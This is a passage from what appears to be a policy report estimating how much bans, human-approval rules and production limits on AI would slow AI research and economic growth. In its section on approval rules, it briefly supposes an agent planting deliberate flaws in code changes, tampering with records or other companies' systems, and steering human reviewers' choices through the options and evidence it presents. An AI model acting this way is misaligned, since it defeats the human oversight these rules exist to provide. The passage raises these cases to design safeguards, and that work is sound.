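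METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic gives a more direct estimate. Since October 2025, the company's capability scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's best guess is that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Without AI's contribution, the scores would have grown only about 1.2 times as fast as before October 2025, which is 38% slower than the actual pace. The ends of METR's confidence interval give slowdowns of 27% and 51%. This calculation leaves out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so it may slightly understate how much a ban would slow progress.

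### What a ban would cost now

The table applies Greenblatt's rule to several estimates of how much more researchers produce with AI, assuming a lab keeps all its chips. The last column shows how long the lab would need without AI to do the research it now does in a year.

| Estimate | Gain per researcher | Gain in overall pace | Pace lost under a ban | Time for a year's research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
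| METR survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.2 | 17% | 14 months |
| METR survey, highest median | 2 | 1.5 | 32% | 18 months |
| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.7 | 40% | 20 months |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 | 53% | 26 months |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 3.9 | 75% | 47 months |

A reasonable estimate is that a leading lab in late 2026 would lose between a quarter and a half of its research pace, so a year's research would take 16 to 24 months. The lowest figure in the table is probably too low for such a lab, because most people in METR's survey work elsewhere and have less access to the best models. The twelvefold figure is probably much too high, since a 3.9-fold gain in overall pace is hard to reconcile with capability scores that grew only 1.9 times as fast. But the twelvefold figure is for Anthropic's best internal model, whose work may not have affected the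 scores yet. If so, the loss could be more than half.

Even the fourfold figure implies a smaller immediate loss than the earlier calculation in which a ban cut growth to a quarter. That calculation applied the fourfold gain to all research effort, including experiments, while the table assumes that chips are as productive as before. But if better models would have sped up later research, the loss would grow for as long as the ban lasted.

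Chips that now run agents could run experiments instead, which would reduce the cost of a ban. Some evidence suggests that labs adapt this way. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the computing capacity assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Capacity assigned to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. But OpenAI's researchers could still use AI agents, so the episode shows only that a lab can quickly find other uses for its chips.

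The first months of a ban would probably be worse than the table suggests. Many engineers have not written code by hand for some time, and one Anthropic employee had not done so for about five months. They would also have to maintain a large amount of AI-written code that people may have approved without reading closely. A lab with time to prepare could reduce these problems, for example by having agents document the code before the ban began.

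### Why the cost could be very different in 2028

The gains from AI have been changing too quickly for an estimate from late 2026 to hold for long. According to Kwa, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at leading labs by early 2027. If Kwa's estimate is right, Anthropic had passed that point by mid-2026. Respondents to METR's survey expected slower change, with AI multiplying the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and by 2.5 a year later.

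How much AI speeds up AI research depends heavily on whether agents learn to judge research as well as they carry it out. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system could choose good questions and recognise dead ends, it could do much of the work that people now do, and a ban would remove most of a lab's research labour. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude did the grading.

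If AI's judgement improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck, and faster coding will add less and less. A ban might then cost about as much in 2028 as it would now. With gains of between 2.5 and 12 times per researcher, Greenblatt's rule gives a loss of 40% to 75%, though the true loss could fall outside this range. The rule assumes that extra labour always helps, but it won't if there are too few chips to test the resulting ideas.

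More chips would speed up research even under a ban. Kwa considers a case in which a lab's compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. Research would then be about 5.1 times as fast as with today's chips and no AI. AI accounts for a factor of 2, and the extra chips for a factor of about 2.5. A ban would halve the lab's pace, but the lab would still do research faster than Kwa estimates Anthropic did with AI in mid-2026.

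## What it costs to keep some research tasks human

A partial limit costs less than a full ban because AI can still do some of the work, and how much less depends on which tasks the rule reserves for people. Reserving a task that AI can't do yet costs nothing at first. Cunningham and Shetty think agents do best where they can test ideas cheaply, for example when improving the prompts and software around a finished model. Agents find it harder to improve pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, because only an expensive run shows whether a change works at full scale. Reserving pre-training decisions for people would therefore cost little today, and less than reserving work on prompts.

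### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the total speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the total speed is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI can do 60% of the work five times as fast. People still need 40 hours and AI needs 12, so the project takes 52 hours and the team works 1.92 times as fast as it would without AI. Now suppose a rule reserves half of AI's tasks for people. The project then takes 70 human hours and 6 AI hours, and the team works only 1.32 times as fast as it would without AI, which is 32% slower than before the rule. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published figures for a whole lab on the share of work AI can do and how much faster it does that work.

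Even infinitely fast AI would make the team only 2.5 times as fast without the rule, because the 40 hours of human work would remain, and only 1.43 times as fast with it.

How much time AI can save by improving a piece of code depends on the share of training time that code takes up. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, but this reduced training time by only 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the whole reduction came from that piece of code, it had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Forbidding AI to work on it would have meant losing a saving of about 1% of training time.

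### Why a fixed rule gets more expensive

A rule that reserves particular tasks for people costs more as AI improves, because the work around those tasks gets faster while the reserved tasks do not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a way to estimate how quickly this happens. Tadepalli combines data on how long tasks take people with METR's measure of the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, and estimates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

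The table applies this estimate to the same project. In every case, the rule reserves the same 30 hours of work for people, and AI does all the other work it can. AI works five times as fast as people would.

| Doublings in task length | Speed without the rule | Speed with the rule | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 1.32 | 32% |
| One | 3.05 | 1.76 | 42% |
| Two | 3.98 | 2.04 | 49% |

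At the pace METR measured from 2023 to 2025, two doublings take less than nine months. The team under the rule could never be more than 3.3 times as fast as people working alone, because 30 of the original 100 hours would always remain.

The 60% figure is uncertain. Tadepalli's range of inputs allows anything from 30% to 73%, and a lab would not hand AI a task it fails half the time. A lower figure would delay the rise in cost but not prevent it. To keep the cost steady, a legislator would have to review the list of reserved tasks regularly, and each review would give labs a chance to lobby for a shorter list.

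### Working around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers can sometimes do more of the tasks that have become cheap and fewer of those that are still expensive. For example, they might run 50 quick simulations instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input cannot replace another at all and above 1 if they replace each other easily. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that implies an elasticity of about 0.5 for the typical field. He gives an example from his own work as an economist, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly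 as fast because other tasks still hold it back.

With a value of 0.5, reserving half of AI's tasks for humans reduces the team's speed by 36% when AI is five times as fast, close to the 32% under Amdahl's law. The gap is much wider when AI is infinitely fast: the reduction is 67%, compared with 43% under Amdahl's law. Flexible researchers gain more from very fast AI, so they lose more when a rule limits their use of it.

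In Jones's model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. People account for about two thirds of spending on ordinary research. If AI became infinitely good at a quarter of the tasks people do now, and existing machines became infinitely good at theirs, progress would be at most four times as fast. If AI took over 90% of human tasks, the limit would be 225 times as fast. A rule that reserved half of the tasks people do now for people would limit the speedup to nine times, no matter how capable AI became. Limiting the share of tasks AI does is therefore an effective way to prevent extreme acceleration, but it could be very expensive.

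AI research may have fewer natural bottlenecks than the fields Jones has in mind. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) notes that almost every stage of software development, including testing, happens inside a computer, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. Drug research, by contrast, has to pause for physical experiments. A rule requiring a person in the software cycle would create a similar pause.

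In Tadepalli's model, permanently reserving even a small share of research tasks for people would eventually stop a self-sustaining acceleration, because a fixed number of people would have to do the reserved work. But with Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for the elasticity of substitution, reserving 5% of tasks would still let research capacity grow about 2,000-fold before it reached a ceiling.

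Tadepalli suggests instead slowing the growth of AI's efficiency, meaning the amount of research it can do with a given amount of compute. In the model, an acceleration needs AI both to take over more tasks and to become more efficient, and efficiency is the weaker force in 80% of simulations. At the central estimate, reducing the return to research on efficiency by about 6% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration. But estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, so a regulator could not tell whether 6% was the right amount. The model also leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments.

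### Adding compute

Experiments need chips as well as people. Suppose that research output is

labour^(1/3) × compute^(2/3)

The exponents come from spending shares. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If a lab divides its budget efficiently, this share equals the elasticity of output with respect to labour.

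With the same chips, making labour 1.92 times as productive then multiplies output by only 1.24. A full ban would reduce research speed by about a fifth, and reserving half of AI's tasks for humans would reduce it by 12%. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, a full ban would reduce it by 30%. The earlier estimate for a leading lab, between a quarter and a half, is higher mainly because it allows for larger gains per researcher.

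With these exponents, losing 10% of labour lowers output by 3%, but leaving 10% of the chips idle lowers it by 7%. A rule that makes engineers write more code by hand may therefore reduce output less than one that leaves a cluster idle until someone signs an approval.

### Can researchers replace chips?

The formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 1, and nobody knows whether that is right. More or better researchers might design experiments so carefully that a lab needs to run fewer. But a new training method may always need a large test, however much thought has gone into it.

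Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two are easy to substitute, labs should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

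But frontier models also grew much larger, so a realistic experiment needed far more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of a lab's largest models, instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

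Neither estimate is solid, partly because both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also applied a figure for OpenAI's 2024 split of compute between research and training to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a lab could run never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on that number. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

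The table shows how much the answer matters for a full ban, assuming that labour's share of spending is one third before AI arrives and that the number of chips is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Cost of a ban if AI makes labour 1.92 times as productive | Cost if AI makes labour 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 2.58 | 22% | 69% |

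The cost is about a fifth for modest AI gains, unless the elasticity is well below 0.5, but it could be less than a third or more than two thirds for a tenfold gain. This uncertainty therefore matters much more for a rule meant to last ten years than for one that expires after one year.

If AI did not speed up research, a ban would not slow it, but the ban would gain no time either. METR's best guess is that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with AI having no effect on research speed.

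### Three rules for one project

Many proposals would let AI do the work but require a person to approve it. The cost then depends on what needs approval and how often. Suppose the earlier 100-hour project involves 500 code changes and five large experiments. Choosing the research direction takes 10 of the 40 hours of work that only people can do.

One possible rule requires a person to approve every change. If each approval takes two minutes, the project takes 69 hours instead of 52. A narrower rule requires approval only for large experiments. If each decision takes half an hour of review and another half hour of waiting, the project takes 57 hours. A third rule lets agents work freely once a person has chosen the research direction. This adds no time today, because people already choose the direction.

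The table compares these rules now and in a future where AI can do every part of the project 20 times as fast as people. The loss estimates account for compute, using the exponents of one third and two thirds, and assume that the lab's chips stay busy with other work.

| Rule | Project hours now | Research speed lost now | Project hours later | Research speed lost later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 52 | None | 5 | None |
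| Approve every change | 69 | 9% | 22 | 39% |
| Approve large experiments | 57 | 3% | 10 | 21% |
| People choose the direction | 52 | None | 14.5 | 30% |

Requiring humans to choose research directions costs nothing now, but later it would cost more than requiring them to approve large experiments. By then, a person would be spending 10 hours on a choice AI could make in half an hour. Lawmakers who picked this rule because labs accepted it easily might later find the labs much less willing to keep it.

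The number of approvals may also change. A lab that runs more agents will have more code changes to approve, while its number of large experiments depends on its supply of chips. If agents made five times as many changes, approving all of them would take 83 hours, while reviewing the same five large experiments would still take two and a half hours.

### How waiting time grows

The half hour of waiting assumes that the reviewer is free about half the time. Delays grow very quickly when reviewers are busier. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour on average per experiment and so can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where submissions arrive at random times and some take longer to review than others, the average time from submission to decision is the average review time divided by the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free.

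| Submissions per day | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 12 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 14 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 15 | 94% | 8 hours |
| 16 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 14 submissions a day to 15 adds half an hour of work but doubles the delay. Adding a second reviewer shortens the delay even if the number of submissions also doubles. Two people sharing a queue of 30 submissions a day would each be as busy as one person handling 15, but the average delay would be about four hours instead of eight. Agents that work through the night would lengthen the delay, because their submissions would all be waiting in the morning.

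Delays are especially expensive when they leave chips idle. If a lab reserves chips for a 24-hour experiment and a decision then takes eight hours, the chips are idle a quarter of the time. Across the whole lab, this would reduce output by about 17%. The lab could avoid much of the loss by keeping a stock of approved experiments ready to run. That is harder when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as it often does when an agent gradually improves a design.

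A rule could limit these delays by requiring enough reviewers that each has, say, a quarter of the day free. This would look wasteful to a manager and take skilled people away from research. But it would cost less than idle chips and remove much of the pressure to approve things quickly.

### When approval becomes a formality

A lab whose reviewers can't keep up can also clear the queue by spending less time on each decision. One person reviewing 500 changes in an eight-hour day has 58 seconds for each. With five times as many changes, she has 12 seconds. The lab would formally comply with the rule and lose little speed, but she could not understand most of what she approved. Review had already become lighter at the software company that He and colleagues studied, even though no law had forced the extra work on anyone.

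Labs would normally respond by automating the checks. Jones expects AI that can verify its own work to matter a great deal, because it reduces the need for costly human verification. A strict approval rule would prevent that saving. Human approval is the purpose of the rule if the lab can't trust its AI, but it wastes money if a computer can test the result just as well, as it can when the AI is trying to make a program faster.

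Requiring human approval for large experiments probably provides the most oversight for the research speed lost. If the five large experiments use 90% of the project's compute, five careful decisions cover most of its compute use and slow research by 3%. Approving every change covers the rest but slows research three times as much. The reviewer of a large experiment also has time to ask what the new model will learn, who will test it and what would make the lab stop.

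The rule would need to count compute by project as well as by run, so that many small experiments couldn't get around it. It would also miss some of the most worrying behaviour, because an agent can tamper with its records or break into another company's systems without running a large experiment. The lab would still need automated monitoring and restricted access.

Human choice of research direction can also become a formality. An agent might present three plans and a long analysis favouring one of them to a person who has ten minutes to decide. The person would still choose, but the agent would have set the options and supplied the evidence. To keep the choice real, the rule could require people to write down the goal and the conditions for stopping before they see the agent's plans.

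For ordinary code changes, the reviewer would make better use of her time by inspecting a random sample after the fact. In the 17 hours it takes to glance at all 500 changes, she could study 50 of them for 20 minutes each, and no change would have to wait for her approval. If an agent had put deliberate flaws into 20 of the 500, she would have a nearly 90% chance of including at least one of them in her sample. But if only one change were flawed, she would probably miss it, and she might find any flaws she did catch only after they had done damage. Changes to security controls, monitoring or the tests themselves would therefore still need approval in advance.

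## Limits on AI in production

A law could keep AI systems out of AI research entirely and still let them design chips, run the factories that make them and manage the data centres that use them. More chips allow larger training runs and more copies of each finished model, so AI progress can speed up through production as well as through research. Limits on production would affect much more of the rest of the economy than limits on research.

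### What AI does in the making of hardware

In 2021 Google researchers described a system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and reward where to place the main blocks of a chip. It took less than six hours to do a job that can take engineers months, and Google used it on its own AI chips. Outside researchers disputed how much better it was than commercial design software. In 2025 Google reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary parts from a circuit that multiplies tables of numbers. Engineers checked the change and included it in a forthcoming chip.

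Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The circuits are so small that the light blurs, so working out the right mask pattern takes an enormous amount of computing. Nvidia said in 2024 that it had doubled the speed of this step by using an AI model to generate an initial pattern and conventional physics software to correct it.

In data centres, AI helps with cooling and scheduling. In 2018, Google let an AI system directly control the cooling of several data centres, with operators ready to take over, and reported energy savings of about 30%. AlphaEvolve later found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Construction remains mostly human work. Robots have helped build other robots for decades, for example at the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, but people design the machines and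 repair the line when it stops.

Forbidding any one of these uses would cost little. Without AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, Google would need about 0.7% more computers for the same work. But most of these cases are older than today's best agents. Hardware vendors also don't systematically report how much of the work AI does, so larger gains could have gone unnoticed.

### Two slower loops

In the first loop, AI helps engineers design better chips or build factories sooner, which gives labs more computing power to train and run more AI. In the second, more capable AI earns its owners more money, and they spend part of it on more chips.

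Both loops are slower than the feedback loop in algorithms, because a lab can adopt a better training method within weeks, while a new chip has to be designed, tested and manufactured. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the loops beyond algorithms may take five to 20 years to transform society, compared with a few months for algorithms alone.

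Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop through money also works inside a single company, whose revenue pays for more chips and data, so it does not need the whole economy to grow faster. They consider it obvious that this is already happening. In their extended condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the combined strength of the core loop and these economic loops must still be above 1.

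The earlier calibration gave the core loop a strength of about 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply the other 0.44 needed for acceleration. By this report's calculation, they would do so if each extra point on the capabilities index raised a lab's revenue by about 4%. If a law kept AI out of research, the core loop would contribute nothing, and the required revenue gain would rise to about 9% per point. A ban on automated research would therefore make acceleration harder but would not rule it out.

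This calculation assumes that a lab's computing power grows in step with its revenue, that chip prices stay the same, and that compute supplies two thirds of research effort. The assumption about prices is the weakest. One lab can buy more chips without affecting the price much, but if every lab tries to, prices rise until factories expand. Revenue growth from finding new customers for an old model also does not count. Cunningham and colleagues list five more quantities that someone would have to estimate before applying the full condition, including how output responds to capability.

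### How the loops combine

Several weak feedback loops can together accelerate growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the feedback between research sectors and the feedback from higher output paying for more research together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

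Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two sectors: AI research, which improves algorithms, and chip production, which adds computing power. If algorithms are 1% better, yearly gains are 0.6% larger in algorithms and 0.5% larger in computing power. If there is 1% more computing power, yearly gains are 0.6% larger in computing power and 0.5% larger in algorithms. Each sector alone has a strength of 0.6, so its growth would gradually fade without more people or money. But if both are 1% ahead, yearly gains in both are 1.1% larger, which is enough for growth to speed up.

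Now suppose a law keeps AI out of one sector. People there still build on their own past progress, with an effect of 0.3. Human AI researchers can also use extra chips for experiments, with an effect of 0.2, but better algorithms no longer help chip production if AI can't work in it. The table gives the combined strength of the loops in three versions of this economy. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the two-by-two table of effects.)

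| Rule | Both sectors have a strength of 0.6 | Production has 1.1, research 0.6 | Research has 1.1, production 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| No AI in research | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| No AI in production | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

If neither sector can accelerate alone, either ban is enough to prevent acceleration, and a legislator could choose the cheaper one. If production can sustain its own acceleration, a ban on automated research won't stop it. If research can sustain its own acceleration, keeping AI out of chip factories slows growth but doesn't stop it from accelerating. The example leaves out revenue from AI, which could pay for more chips under either ban, even if people made all of them.

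The threshold for explosive growth could be surprisingly low. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. A task in hardware research counts about ten times as much towards the threshold as a task in making final goods, because progress in hardware has run into diminishing returns much more slowly. This suggests that AI in chip design could make up for part of the acceleration prevented by a ban on AI in software research, and that a production limit would do most to prevent acceleration if it concentrated on chip design and left ordinary factories alone.

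In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output approaches infinity within six years. Infinite output is impossible in a real economy, so the result is best read as meaning that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that tasks are easy to substitute for one another, so the work that only people can do never holds up everything else. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but argue that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to overcome them. They also note that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to show it. One of them, Anton Korinek, now leads economic research at Anthropic's institute, though he did this work at the University of Virginia.

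### Growth without new discoveries

Automating production could transform the economy even if research stopped. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic theory on AI that can do essentially all work, and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough on its own.

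Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put numbers on the case with no technological progress at all. They call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30% a year. In their model, the economy invests part of its output in AI workers and other machines, and growth passes 30% if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

Enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, by one estimate. At that price, explosive growth would require the economy to invest about 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing power, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But hardware prices were halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

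The cost figure leaves out robot bodies, and Erdil and Besiroglu noted that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. The model also assumes AI that can replace an average worker in any job, which no current system can do. A research ban could delay this kind of growth for a long time if it were imposed before such AI existed, but it would do little afterwards, because the economy would only have to make more copies of what it already had.

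### Weak links

The argument for much slower growth is based on bottlenecks across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In this model, automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, but production still needs work that machines can't do. People and money therefore shift towards that work, and the economy ends up growing about as fast as the work improves.

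In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calls these tasks weak links. He observes that each of us has access to 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

A law that reserves tasks for people creates a weak link on purpose. The long-run ceiling it puts on output follows from a formula in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If machines became infinitely good at everything else, output could rise at most by a factor of

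(1 / share of spending on the reserved tasks)^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The table applies their formula to three sizes of reservation.

| Share of spending reserved for people | Ceiling if σ = 0.3 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times today's output | 2 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
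| 5% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The formula also assumes that the number of people doing the reserved tasks stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let everyone who loses other work move into the reserved tasks. With 10% of tasks reserved and σ at 0.5, this raises the ceiling from ten times today's output to 100 times. A rule that reserved a tenth of tasks for people could therefore still permit years of explosive growth before the ceiling slowed it.

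The same formula implies that a ban covering only software would directly cost the economy little. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. Half of all paid work makes up about a third of the economy, and infinite productivity there would raise output by only 18% if σ is 0.3. Most of the cost of keeping AI out of software would come later, from losing discoveries in other fields that better software would have helped people make.

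### What a lasting freeze would cost

Jones and Tonetti's study of past automation gives a rough idea of the cost of a much broader limit. They calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks, US businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023. For example, if productivity had grown by 1% a year, it would have roughly doubled over the period, but without newly automated tasks it would have risen by about a tenth.

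The estimate depends heavily on σ. The loss is 57% if σ is 0.1 and more than 100% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The estimate also relies on ChatGPT's answers to measure how quickly machines took over tasks, and Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary. A limit on AI would also be narrower than a freeze on all automation, because companies could still replace labour with machines that don't use AI. Even so, the result suggests that most of the gain comes from letting machines take on new tasks, which a fixed list of permitted tasks would prevent.

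They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than under steady growth. Leaving 3% of tasks permanently to people makes no visible difference for about 75 years. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

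Permanently reserving the last few tasks for people would thus cost almost nothing in the first future and a great deal in the second. But the 3% in the simulation are the tasks hardest for machines, whereas a rule reserving tasks that AI can already do, such as checking chip designs, would start to cost something at once. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reads Charles Jones's essay as a strong case for the slower future. If that is right, a limit would cost the economy less over the next two decades than the more dramatic models imply.

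Slow growth would not necessarily mean low risk. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. A new drug needs every step to work, from design to manufacturing, while someone attacking the financial system needs to break only one part of it. A law that reserved many ordinary jobs for people could give up a large part of the benefits while leaving an AI system just as able to help a hacker.

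### Could such a limit last?

Erdil and Besiroglu thought that regulation might delay the economic effects of AI but was unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They judged widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century to be about as likely as not. The measures they listed that could slow growth included restrictions on large training runs, a strict reading of copyright law that kept training data from developers, and bans on AI in particular activities. A rule against unsupervised AI in hospitals, for instance, would create what they called an "artificial bottleneck".

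They doubted that governments could keep such rules in place for decades, mainly because the potential gains are so large. If AI could multiply output many times over, every country with a limit would have a strong reason to drop it, and every company to get around it. AI could also bring an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expected regulation to resemble the rules on nuclear power less than nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

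The closest historical parallel to limits on AI in production is England's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. The bans were meant to keep England's manufacturing technology at home, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s. England repealed the bans in the 1840s as futile.

Chips are harder to copy than spinning machines, which weakens the parallel. A skilled worker could rebuild a spinning machine from memory, but nobody could rebuild a modern chip factory that way, and the most advanced chips need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. England also used the technology freely while trying to keep it from other countries, whereas a shared limit on AI would bind the countries that agreed to it. Erdil and Besiroglu asked whether regulation could hold growth near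 its historical rate for several decades. A five-year limit, meant to give people time to develop better safeguards, would be much easier to maintain.

### What outsiders can see

Factories, power stations and the power lines to data centres are hard to hide, while a team can change a training method without outsiders noticing. Building a chip factory also takes years, so other countries would have time to react to a violation. Erdil and Besiroglu thought AI's large physical footprint made regulation more plausible than it had been a decade earlier.

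The amount of hardware needed for a given capability falls over time, though. Finishing a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the same rate of useful operations per chip as earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition in which algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine to 16 months. After five years of such gains, the same result would take about 3,000 to 21,500 chips, even if the chips had not improved. Erdil and Besiroglu feared that enforcement would eventually require surveillance everywhere, since human brains achieve human-level ability with very little energy.

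A satellite can photograph a chip factory but can't show whether an AI system laid out the circuits or adjusted the machines. Chip design happens almost entirely on computers, so it is nearly as hard to observe as AI research, yet Davidson and colleagues estimate that automation adds most to acceleration in hardware research. Enforcing a rule against AI in chip design would require inspectors with access to company records. A cap on the number of chips or on the power supplied to data centres would be easier to check from outside, but would leave fewer chips for hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI.

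## Weighing the delay against its cost

A limit on automated research is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits it postpones. In the simplest version of the test, a limit pays if

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value of what a catastrophe would destroy > output, health and knowledge lost through the delay

Economists compare lives with output by putting a money value on a life, based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live at about $10 million, and puts the average American's consumption at about $40,000 a year.

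Suppose a limit delays AI progress by one year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill everyone. Our 40-year-old then consumes 1% less in each of her remaining years, which costs her $16,000. New treatments that would have prevented one death in ten also arrive a year late. If her chance of dying that year is 1% without them, it is 0.1 percentage points higher than it would have been with them, which costs her the equivalent of another $10,000. The delay costs her $26,000 in total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.26 percentage points. This estimate includes the benefits of new knowledge only where they add to consumption or health.

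The two assumptions that matter most are how much the delay lowers the risk and how quickly AI would have made people richer. The table shows her net gain or loss for different values of each.

| Consumption lost in each later year | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 0.5 points | Risk falls by 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$16,000 | +$24,000 | +$174,000 |
| 3% | −$48,000 | −$8,000 | +$142,000 |
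| 8% | −$128,000 | −$88,000 | +$62,000 |

The bottom row shows roughly what a year's delay would cost if AI raised annual growth from 2% to 10%. If AI raised growth to 30%, which Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, the delay would leave consumption about 22% lower, and the risk would have to fall by about 3.6 percentage points to justify the delay.

A short limit would probably cost less than these faster scenarios imply, because people could keep using the models they already have. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves again. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in widely used software, faster than people could fix them.

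Nobody can measure how much a given limit would lower the risk, and most of the disagreement is about the size of that reduction. The example also ignores future generations, and it treats a 1% loss of consumption as equally bad however rich people become. The economic models below show how much assumptions like these affect the results.

### Growth against extinction

Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone richer for as long as it runs but could kill everyone in any given year. It is worth running as long as

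yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life, in years of consumption < yearly growth from AI

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six years of consumption. If the AI produces 10% growth a year, it is therefore worth running only if the yearly risk of death from it is below about 1.7%. At a risk of 2%, people should switch it off at once. At 1%, they should start it but stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

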